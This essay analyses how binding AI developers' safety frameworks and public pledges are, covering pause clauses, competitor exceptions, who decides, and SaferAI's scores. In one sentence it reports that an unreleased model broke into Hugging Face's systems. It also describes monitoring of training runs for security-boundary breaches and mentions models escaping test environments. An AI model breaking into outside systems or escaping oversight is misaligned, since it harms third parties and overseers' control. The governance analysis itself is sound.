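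OpenAI's halt clause has no "may" in it, and no exception of its own for cost or competition. Its weak point is the word "specified", because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has worked out what a Critical standard would be, which it can do on paper. Putting the safeguards in place is a separate requirement, and the test is again whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI also placed the halt in a column headed "guidelines", though elsewhere the framework states plainly that Critical systems "require" safeguards during development. On balance this is a duty, though a lawyer for the company would have some grounds to argue otherwise.

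A second weakness is that the duty to stop training, the firmest promise in the framework, depends partly on tests that OpenAI may decide not to run. The duty is useful only if someone tests the model during training. Every covered model goes through the automated tests before deployment, but during development OpenAI has to pick a checkpoint for testing only if its own forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. Its advisers also keep "discretion" over when to ask for a deeper study of a model that may be close to Critical.

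OpenAI also has no general rule, like the one in Anthropic's version 2.2, to treat a model as dangerous if the company cannot show otherwise. Its framework says that models "forecasted to reach" Critical need additional safeguards during development, but it doesn't say whether the halt applies to a model that might be Critical. That case arose on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

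In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. This wording did not commit OpenAI to an update, and a model reached Critical before one was made. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the model Critical for cybersecurity under the existing thresholds. The same post set out the safeguards OpenAI thought such a model needed and declared them sufficient for release. The framework's appendix had described security practices only for High models. Nothing in the framework obliges OpenAI to publish its Critical standard or to announce when it has finished specifying one, so an outsider cannot be sure when a halt should end.

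### The adviser and the chief executive

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the test results, judges the safeguards and recommends what to do. It can find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a more limited release. It "will strive" to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

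OpenAI Leadership, defined as the CEO or a person the CEO designates, then decides. Leadership can approve or reject the SAG's advice, can accept "any residual risks", and can act without the SAG's participation, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms and need Leadership's approval to stay on.

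If the SAG thinks a High model is unsafe, the CEO can still release it without breaking the rule by finding that its safeguards are sufficient. The duty to have sufficient safeguards still applies, and on a strict reading the CEO has no permission to ignore it, but the CEO makes the final decision about whether it has been met.

The board is the only real check inside the company. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and "where necessary" the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. The board can therefore stop a release, but this power is permissive, because the framework does not require the board to review any particular launch beforehand.

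OpenAI amends its framework through the same process. The SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, which then goes through "the standard decision-making process", ending with the CEO. The CEO, whom the framework constrains most, can therefore rewrite it unless the board steps in. At Anthropic, by contrast, the board has to approve a change to the policy.

### When a rival goes first

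OpenAI's competitor clause covers a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. In that case OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", on four conditions:

- OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
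- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

"Could" loosens an existing duty, as "might" did in Anthropic's old footnote, but the conditions still constrain OpenAI. A rumour about a rival's unreleased model would not satisfy the confirmation requirement, and OpenAI cannot use the clause without saying so. Fortune's summary was that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, which is fair but leaves out these conditions.

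Suppose Brackwater releases a model that gives novices serious help with a known pathogen, and puts no filters on it. OpenAI has a similar model ready for release, with expensive filters that often block legitimate biologists. OpenAI confirms what Brackwater has done, announces that it is relaxing its own filters, and remains more protective than Brackwater. Even weak filters would be more protective than none, so the least careful company in the market sets the minimum. The condition about overall risk might still stop OpenAI, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself. If anybody who wants the dangerous help can already get it from Brackwater, one more source adds little risk. It may add a lot if some people are put off by having to find an obscure model, or if Brackwater's model is later withdrawn.

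Rivals can also affect the outcome in a less visible way, to which none of the four conditions apply. When the SAG decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, OpenAI tells it to consider "the baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and the safeguards on them. So the SAG could find weaker safeguards "sufficient" because a rival's model has already been released, without anybody invoking the competitor clause or telling the public. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, subject to redaction, but readers would have to notice for themselves that the reasoning relied on rivals, which the competitor clause would have required OpenAI to disclose.

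### A rewrite without a new text

In August 2026 OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it "will evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company was already rewriting the framework, after an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

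OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for its Preparedness Framework by early December. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still assesses models as High or Critical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's finding that both new models are Critical for cybersecurity. In May, OpenAI published a separate document to explain its compliance with new laws, but that document does not replace the framework, which OpenAI (2026) wrote then "remains the foundation".

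OpenAI has instead published a set of working rules, some of which are more exact than anything in the framework. It now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an alert. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they "are expected to pause the activity".

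This is a rather good pause clause. It has an observable trigger and a deadline, and it defaults to a pause when there is doubt. But its scope is narrow, since it stops one activity and not the development of a model, and "expected to" is closer to Bradner's SHOULD than to MUST. It also appears in a blog post, with no stated procedure for changing it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, is the likeliest preview of the new framework. It argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. If OpenAI adopted this as a rule, it would have to make its case before training continued, whereas the 2025 text mostly calls for one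 before release. The wording "should be required" recommends a rule that is not yet in force. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is working on a framework to codify the practice.

### Five more frameworks

The other large developers wrote much shorter clauses. The table compares OpenAI's text with five frameworks from 2025: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 2.0), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, all from February, and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, from August. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

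| Framework | Trigger | Verb and act | Who decides | Effect of rivals | Who may amend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Model reaches High | "Must" have sufficient safeguards before deployment | CEO or designee, advised by the SAG; the board may reverse | "Could adjust" safeguards, on four conditions | CEO or designee, advised by the SAG |
| OpenAI, Critical | Model reaches Critical | "Halt further development" until a standard exists | As for High | As for High | As for High |
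| Google DeepMind | Model reaches a critical capability level | Release "only after" approval of a safety case; a hold on development is optional | Internal governance councils | Adoption "may depend" on what others do | Google |
| Meta | Model reaches High or Critical risk | "Do not release" at High; "Stop development" at Critical | Meta | Critical only if the model "uniquely" enables an attack | Meta |
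| Microsoft | A risk Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate | "Will pause development and deployment" | Senior executives | Counts help beyond what current tools give | Microsoft, after its Chief Responsible AI Officer's review |
| Amazon | Model reaches a threshold and safeguards fall short | "Will not deploy" | Senior leaders | Counts help beyond what public tools give | Amazon |
| xAI | Model exceeds set rates on named tests | Keep below the rates as a condition of deployment | xAI | None in the test limits | xAI |

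Amazon's framework is the plainest version of the common pattern. Amazon tests a model before release, applies safeguards if it judges that the model has reached a threshold, and will not deploy the model if it judges that the safeguards do not work well enough.

**Google DeepMind** departs from the pattern by making its whole framework conditional. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, reasoning that they protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them, and warned that its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. Unlike OpenAI's competitor clause, this exception doesn't require a particular rival, a confirmed lapse or a public admission. It is the widest exception of the six, since some developer will almost always lack similar protections. The underlying argument, which Anthropic would adopt a year later, has some merit,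 but a reader can't tell from the text which of the promises hold at any given moment.

Google DeepMind's release rule is reasonably strict where it applies. Once a model has reached a critical capability level, the company can make it generally available only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. Version 3.0, from September 2025, extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The language on development is looser. If available safeguards may not be enough, the company's response "may" include putting development on hold. The 2024 text offered a pause or "additional protocols", so neither version required Google DeepMind to stop training.

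**Meta** used the bluntest verbs, but its condition for stopping development is very hard to meet. A model is Critical only if it would uniquely enable one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the way it plans to deploy the model. The word "uniquely" works as a competitor clause, because if Brackwater's model could already enable the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model does not uniquely enable it and that the order to stop development does not apply. Meta's High category covers models that give significant help without making the attack possible by themselves. For these, the instruction is to hold back release while Meta reduces the risk.

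**Microsoft** made the broadest promise. If it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause both development and deployment until its methods can address the risk. Unlike OpenAI's and Meta's commitments, this clause has no separate, higher threshold for stopping training. But Microsoft's risk assessment qualifies the promise by considering how much help a model gives beyond the tools already available, including models whose weights anyone can download. Amazon defines its threshold for weapons in a similar way. The baseline rises each time somebody releases a stronger open model, so the same Microsoft model then adds less and may no longer count as a risk that needs mitigating. OpenAI avoids this problem at the threshold by using a fixed comparison with 2021, but the SAG's instructions show that the problem remains for its safeguards.

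**xAI** is the only one of the six to tie release to published pass marks. Its model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and lie in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test of whether models under pressure say things they do not believe. An outsider with access to the model could check whether it meets these limits. But the limit on lying is too loose to ensure honesty, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. A precise limit set too loosely can oblige a company to do less than a vague one applied in good faith, and xAI could also change the limit or the test.

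### Duties to act and duties to report

A framework can require a company to withhold a model, but much of the obligatory language in these documents concerns procedures, such as testing the model, writing a report and sending it to somebody. OpenAI puts every covered model through its automated tests and submits the results to the SAG. For major releases, it will publish what it tested and why it decided to deploy. It will also investigate reports from employees that it has broken the framework. A company that skipped these required steps would be in breach even if the model turned out to be harmless.

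OpenAI's commitments are much more permissive when they involve outsiders. It will work with independent testers only if it deems that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Its Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to hear from independent experts. Google DeepMind's commitment to governments is similarly permissive. If one of its models reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated danger to public safety, the company would "aim to" share information with the appropriate authorities.

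These procedural duties are useful because it is easier to show that a report is missing than that a safeguard was insufficient. But a company can carry out all of them and still release the model. If OpenAI runs the tests, writes both reports, hears the SAG's objections and publishes a fair summary, it has followed the procedure, even if the CEO's decision to go ahead was a bad one.

### Training as well as release

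A model may be halfway through training when tests show that it has crossed a company's threshold and that no adequate safeguard exists. In that case, Amazon and xAI can keep training, because Amazon's duty not to deploy and xAI's pass marks apply only at release. Google DeepMind can choose whether to stop.

Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta made firm promises about training. Microsoft's applies to any risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. OpenAI and Meta promise to halt only at Critical, so either may keep improving a model rated High. OpenAI must protect a High model with strong security controls during development, which might imply a pause if the controls were missing, but its framework does not say so explicitly, whereas Anthropic's once did. The difference between rules on training and rules on release matters more as companies use their own models heavily before anyone outside sees them.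 A rule about release does not prevent a model from escaping a test environment or being stolen from a training cluster.

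## How much discretion do researchers find when they score the frameworks?

Researchers find a great deal of discretion. Stelling and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, and the median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every point would reach 54%. SaferAI first published the study in December 2025 and later revised it.

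The researchers scored the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, most of which concern risk management in general, such as whether a company looks for unfamiliar dangers or has an internal auditor. A mark of 18% therefore does not mean that 18% of a framework is binding. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, the researchers give a mark, the quotations behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

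Each mark is one of seven values from 0% to 100%. A company gets 10% if it barely acknowledges the point, 50% if it addresses the point with important gaps, and 100% only if it meets the highest possible standard. Permissive language lowers the mark, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

### How a pause clause gets its mark

Under criterion 2.2.4, a company should commit to pausing development or deployment when it cannot show that its safeguards meet the required standard. It should also have a process for pausing before the risk becomes unacceptable, and another for withdrawing a model already in use.

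Anthropic scored 50%. The researchers quoted the promise in version 2.2 of its policy that "we will pause training" and noted that Anthropic would withdraw a deployed model as a last resort. They marked the policy down because it let two executives approve interim measures that it did not define in advance, and they asked for an explicit level of risk at which development would stop.

Google DeepMind got 10%, because the researchers found rules on approving a release but no clear commitment to put development on hold.

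xAI also got 50%, which is harder to defend, because its framework says only that the company "may temporarily fully shut down" a system that would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. The researchers call this "heavily hedged". They give xAI some credit because its published pass marks could amount to a policy of holding back deployment, but they note that it sets no threshold for stopping development. Amazon says flatly that it "will not deploy" a model with inadequate safeguards, yet it got 25%. The researchers object that Amazon doesn't promise to stop development, but neither does xAI, so it is not obvious why xAI deserves twice Amazon's mark.

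The table lists the scores for pausing alongside the overall scores. The last column shows how clearly each framework explains who decides whether a model goes ahead, and on what basis.

| Company | Overall score | Policy on pausing | Procedure for go/no-go decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 75% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 75% |
| Meta | 21% | 50% | 75% |
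| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 75% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 75% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 25% | 50% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 50% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 10% |

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their decision procedures, but none scored above 50% for its policy on pausing. The frameworks specify who will make decisions more clearly than they limit what those people may decide.

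The overall score hardly reflects any of this. The pause criterion makes up 20% of a subgroup that makes up 65% of one of the four groups, so its share of the total is 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25, or 3.25%. If Anthropic had deleted its pause clause, it would have lost about 1.6 points and still been well ahead of every company except OpenAI. The marks for individual criteria are therefore a much better guide than the ranking to how much a framework binds its author.

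### Where the discretion lies

According to the study, most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing. This description fits Google DeepMind and xAI better than Anthropic (in version 2.2), OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, whose pause clauses all had firm verbs. Microsoft still scored only 25%, and the researchers list its vague trigger as a weakness. In these four frameworks, most of the discretion lies in the trigger and with the executives who judge whether it has been met.

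Companies also keep discretion by leaving their safeguards to be specified later. A company can hardly fall short of "adequate" safeguards if it has not said what "adequate" means. OpenAI lists "potential" safeguards without committing to them, Google DeepMind describes measures it "may include", and Anthropic had not said what protections an ASL-4 model would need. No company scored more than 10% for setting numerical standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that attempts to get around them succeed less than 1% of the time.

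Some of this vagueness is defensible because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work, but that doesn't excuse vagueness about governance. Companies are more specific about protecting their models from theft, where they can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity. The best mark there is 74%, against 40% for safeguards against misuse. Amazon earned the 74% with nearly three pages of security measures, down to the encryption standards it uses. Better governance doesn't require a scientific breakthrough either, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. A company that combined its peers' best governance practices would score 75%, but the median is 20%, and seven of the twelve companies got nothing for internal audit.

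Several frameworks measure risk against what competitors do. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, allows the company to consider whether another developer's public model has the same dangerous capability and weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could let standards fall across companies. They also report the opposite concern of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

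Under the marking criteria, a company should not judge its safeguards by other companies' tolerance for risk, so a clause that makes a commitment depend on competitors counts as a defect however good the argument for it. Readers who accept Anthropic's reasons for making its pause depend on competitors will think some of these marks are too low.

### From "would" to "may"

Two companies rewrote their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could compare the old and new wording. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. By August, xAI had dropped the commitment to outside testing and wrote that it "may notify" law enforcement. The researchers found that "may" had replaced "would" throughout the passages they compared.

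Google DeepMind's changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 affected more than the verbs:

- In version 2.0 the company "will" update a safety case as it learns more. In 3.0 it "may" do so "if deemed necessary".
- One threshold for AI research had been progress at, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new threshold is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no number and no dates.
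- Version 2.0 named three councils that could review a model. Version 3.0 refers to the "appropriate governance function".

Each change makes it harder for an outsider to show that Google DeepMind has broken a commitment, although the same rewrite widened its safety reviews. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may simplify its public text while improving what it does in private, or may have learned that the old commitment was a poor one. They object that neither company published an explanation that would let outsiders tell whether this was the case. They contrast this with Anthropic, which explained at length why it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

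The scores predate that change. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which version 3.0 replaced in February 2026. They also scored version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, xAI's August 2025 text, and OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which was still in force in early December 2026. For the other companies, they used the text current during the assessment.

Anthropic's 34% is therefore for a document that is no longer in force. The current pause clause would presumably score below 50%, because it lapses when Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival. The current document might score higher on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write, where all twelve companies got 0%, because Anthropic now lets its external reviewers publish criticism of the company.

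### How far to trust the marks

Stelling and colleagues score only what companies write, not what they do, so a careless company with a detailed document would score higher than a careful one with a thin document. They acknowledge this limit and give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety documentation after promising to share test results. The restriction is an advantage when measuring how much the text obliges a company to do, because good behaviour elsewhere cannot make up for a weak clause.

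A more serious limitation is that the scores mostly reflect whether a company has made a commitment, and much less how good the commitment is. A company can earn credit for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or for hiring outside auditors who lack the expertise to find problems.

The marks also involve judgement, and some look wrong. One criterion asks for numerical capability thresholds. xAI publishes numbers but got 10%, partly because it does not explain why its tests are a good guide to danger. Amazon got 25% for referring to "material uplift", which could be measured, although it does not say how much uplift would count. The study's profile of Google DeepMind still praises the company for its three named councils, even though the study also reports that version 3.0 of the company's framework removed them.

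One researcher first scored three of the four groups of criteria, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. This process should catch careless errors, but it doesn't show how much two people scoring independently would have disagreed. A gap of one or two points between companies means very little, but the gap between Anthropic and Cohere is probably real.

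The researchers took their criteria from an earlier paper, which shares several authors with this study and adapts risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Those industries developed their practices over decades, often by learning from accidents, so low scores for the much younger AI industry are no surprise. The researchers call the standard aspirational, but they defend it because some AI disasters might be irreversible, so the industry shouldn't rely on learning from accidents.

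The 54% figure is useful because it is built from commitments that AI companies have already published, not from what a nuclear regulator would want. Still, no company has adopted all of them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top mark went to a company outside the five that the researchers place at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Firms with less capable models may find it easy to promise precautions that they do not expect to need. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped G42, the Emirati company that came third, write its framework.

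### Other assessments

METR counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, but SaferAI gave only four companies at least half marks for their policies on pausing. Together, these results suggest that pause clauses are common but rarely strong.

SaferAI scores Meta a point above Google DeepMind, but broader scorecards reverse that order. AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's index also ranks Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues explain that these scorecards count work such as safety research and published test results, whereas their own study assesses only the framework, and Meta's is more explicit. The Future of Life Institute's criticisms of missing thresholds and audits match SaferAI's findings, but SaferAI is more lenient on whether frameworks make clear who decides.

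In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rates six systems of AI governance, from the oversight of sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. The ratings range from "strong" to "failing" on requirements drawn from political theory, such as whether an independent body can demand an explanation and impose consequences. Rost considers the voluntary commitments the weakest of the six in institutional design. This is consistent with SaferAI's low marks for governance, but it is one analyst's judgement and doesn't depend on the wording of any particular clause.

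None of these assessments counts modal verbs. SaferAI comes closest, because it marks down permissive wording and tracks the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. A count would be easy to repeat with each new version, and it would have shown xAI's move from "would" to "may". But Brackwater's "We will pause if we judge the risk unacceptable" would have been classed as a firm commitment, even though it lets Brackwater decide whether the risk is unacceptable.

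## What do the OpenAI Charter and joint public pledges bind their signers to?

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to help a competitor under certain conditions, which goes further than any pause clause in the safety frameworks. OpenAI feared that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for safety. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI wrote that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project".

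Taken at face value, this promise would require a bigger sacrifice from OpenAI than a pause would. A company that pauses can resume once its safeguards are ready, but one that joins a rival's project gives up its own. The Charter also requires OpenAI to stop competing when a careful rival is ahead, whereas the competitor clauses in the frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if the rival ahead is careless.

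### Who decides that a rival deserves help?

OpenAI judges whether another project is "value-aligned", "safety-conscious" and "close" to building AGI, because the Charter names no other judge and does not define the first two terms. It is a little more definite about "close", where a typical triggering condition "might be" that the project has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To apply that condition, OpenAI would have to forecast the success of somebody else's unreleased work.

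Suppose Brackwater has an excellent safety record and tells OpenAI that it has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI could reply that Brackwater is overconfident, that Brackwater's safety work is worse than it looks, or that OpenAI's own chance is 70%, so Brackwater is not ahead. OpenAI could sincerely give any of these answers without breaking its promise, and it would have a strong financial reason to find one of them convincing.

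"We commit" is firm wording, since it can hardly be a forecast. OpenAI also uses "commit" for several other promises in the Charter, such as doing the research needed to make AGI safe. The Charter's only "must" is in the claim that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". This describes what OpenAI thinks its strategy needs and creates no duty, but it is in tension with the promise to stop competing.

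The required action is less clear. To "stop competing" might mean ending a training run, withdrawing products or merging the two research teams, and OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's consent, but it could help Brackwater only if Brackwater accepted.

The Charter has no amendment clause, and, as with Brackwater's drafts, nobody outside OpenAI can enforce the promise on the published words alone. A signed case-by-case agreement would let the rival enforce it. The Charter uses a legal term when it says OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity, but whether the mission has legal force depends on OpenAI's corporate documents and its dealings with state officials, not on that phrase.

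### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI once presented the clause as a real constraint. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

The clause is missing from the company's newer statement of principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not mention stepping aside, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. In the nearest passage, OpenAI expects that it will at times have to work with other AGI developers, public authorities and international bodies on serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

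This is a forecast in which OpenAI eventually proceeds. It is broader than the Charter in one respect, because OpenAI expects to hold back even when no careful rival is ahead. But OpenAI would not break a commitment by failing to collaborate, because it has only predicted that it will.

OpenAI has not clearly repealed the old promise. The Charter was still on its website in late June 2026 with the clause intact, but earlier that month OpenAI (2026) had told policymakers that the five April principles guide its work. The company does not appear to have said in 2025 or 2026 whether the clause still holds, or which document prevails if they conflict. This is in tension with Altman's promise in April to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change".

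OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, says that from a commercial perspective competition "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power. It also presents national and human perspectives, so it does not renounce the Charter. In 2018, however, OpenAI described competition near AGI mainly as a danger. Most likely, the Charter's promise formally remains in place but OpenAI no longer plans around it.

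### Three joint pledges

A company that signs a pledge with others in front of governments cannot quietly rewrite the shared text, as it could its own charter. The three main pledges differ a good deal in what they commit signers to do.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest verb | "commit" | "commit not to develop or deploy" | "commit to ensure" |
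| Weakest verb | "intend" | "may evolve" | "recognize" |
| Duty to stop a model | None | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risks below the company's thresholds | None, though signers promise to have the means |
| Who sets the standard | Each company, in effect | Each company | National authorities for safety standards; otherwise mostly each company |
| Deadline | None | A published framework by the next summit | None |
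| Who may enforce | Nobody, on the text alone | Nobody, on the text alone | Nobody, on the text alone |

The White House commitments cover testing, information sharing, security, rewards for people who report flaws, labels for AI-generated content, public reporting and research. Seven companies accepted them in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple a year later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, quote wording that weakens even the strongest verb, "commit". Companies "commit generally to" empowering their trust and safety teams, which would let a company halve its team and still claim to meet the commitment.

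The commitments were also narrow in scope. In July 2023 they applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so they did not cover a company's next model if it trailed the industry's best. In September the White House changed the comparison to the signer's own most advanced model. This brought in companies behind the frontier but still excluded new models weaker than their maker's best. The companies said they "intend" to follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues comes into force.

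### Thresholds of one's own

The Seoul pledge contains the most demanding sentence in the three texts. Signers promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The wording is firm, the prohibited acts are clear, and there is no exception for cost or competition. But each company sets the thresholds, estimates the risk and decides whether any safeguard could reduce it enough.

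Brackwater and a rival could build the same model and agree that, with the best available safeguards, it creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. If Brackwater has set its threshold for such an attack at 1 in 10,000 and the rival has set its own at 1 in 100, the pledge requires Brackwater to stop but allows the rival to continue, even though the danger to the public is identical. The pledge is therefore more restrictive for the company that chose the more cautious threshold.

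Brackwater could also raise its threshold to 1 in 500. The Seoul text says the signers' approaches "may evolve" and asks them to explain such changes in public. In Hohfeld's terms, Brackwater has a duty to stop and a power to change the condition that the duty depends on. The Seoul promise therefore closely resembles Brackwater's "We will pause if we judge the risk unacceptable".

It is somewhat better than that sentence, because a company has to announce its threshold before it knows how its next model will perform. If the company moves the threshold after a bad test, critics can compare the two versions. The text also says that companies "should" set thresholds with input from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate". Letting companies choose was also practical, because no government had an agreed number to offer in May 2024, and sixteen companies from several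 continents might never have agreed to a common one.

Some signers' own frameworks require less than the Seoul pledge. The duties in Amazon's and xAI's frameworks begin only at release, so both companies could keep developing a model when the pledge would require them to stop. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. A signer could reply that its approach has evolved, which the pledge allows, but the same reply would excuse almost any departure from the pledge.

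The Seoul pledge's deadline was more effective. It required each signer to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all issued new or revised frameworks that month, and the deadline very likely explains the timing. Governments were the obvious parties to hold the signers to the promise, but they asked for little. In their statement from that summit, reproduced in dig.watch's *AI Action Summit*, they "note the voluntary commitments" from the earlier meetings.

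### "Where appropriate" in the Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. In the text given in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The promise is unqualified, but a company could satisfy it with a paragraph or a hundred pages.

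The promise on outside testing is much more heavily qualified. Developers will "support" evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The text does not specify who decides what is appropriate, so in practice the developer does. If Brackwater has never let an outsider test a model before release, it can say that an early test would be inappropriate or inconsistent with its existing practices. "Support" is also vague and could mean giving evaluators full access or only answering their emails.

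In the clause of the Paris text that comes closest to requiring a pause, developers promise to put in place "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down any model they are running, even one that is still in training or that only their own staff use. This is a real and useful duty, because a company that cannot stop a model safely cannot keep any promise to pause it. But the text does not say when a company must use the mechanism, so a signer could install it and still leave a model running after it failed every safety test.

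The section on developers uses the word "must", but only after the weaker verb "recognize". Developers "recognize the importance that internal governance must mandate" continuous risk management, monitoring and rigorous internal testing. Recognising that something must happen expresses agreement with an opinion. The same signers only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious incidents, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

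The signers "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities have established or recognised, and they accept those authorities' oversight. This commitment could become much stronger than the rest because it leaves the choice of standard to the authorities, whereas the Seoul pledge left it to the company. Its effect depends on governments, because a company has nothing to comply with where no authority has set a standard. If an authority has set a binding standard, the company already had to obey it.

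The Paris Call refers to the "urgency" of "tangible and immediate results" but sets no dates for them. The signers say they will establish a common framework for evaluating models, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared repository. If they have done none of this by 2030, they can say that the work is continuing. By contrast, anyone could see which companies had missed the Seoul deadline.

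Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the pledge sets no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French safety group, considers it too weak. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

The list of signers is unsettled. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, and describes the statement as still open to new endorsements. The Dutch copy, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. It also adds "verification" to the areas that need immediate results. These differences are small, but they leave unclear which copy the signers agreed to.

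### Did companies keep the White House commitments?

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words, and applied them to all 16 signers. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

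The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13%.

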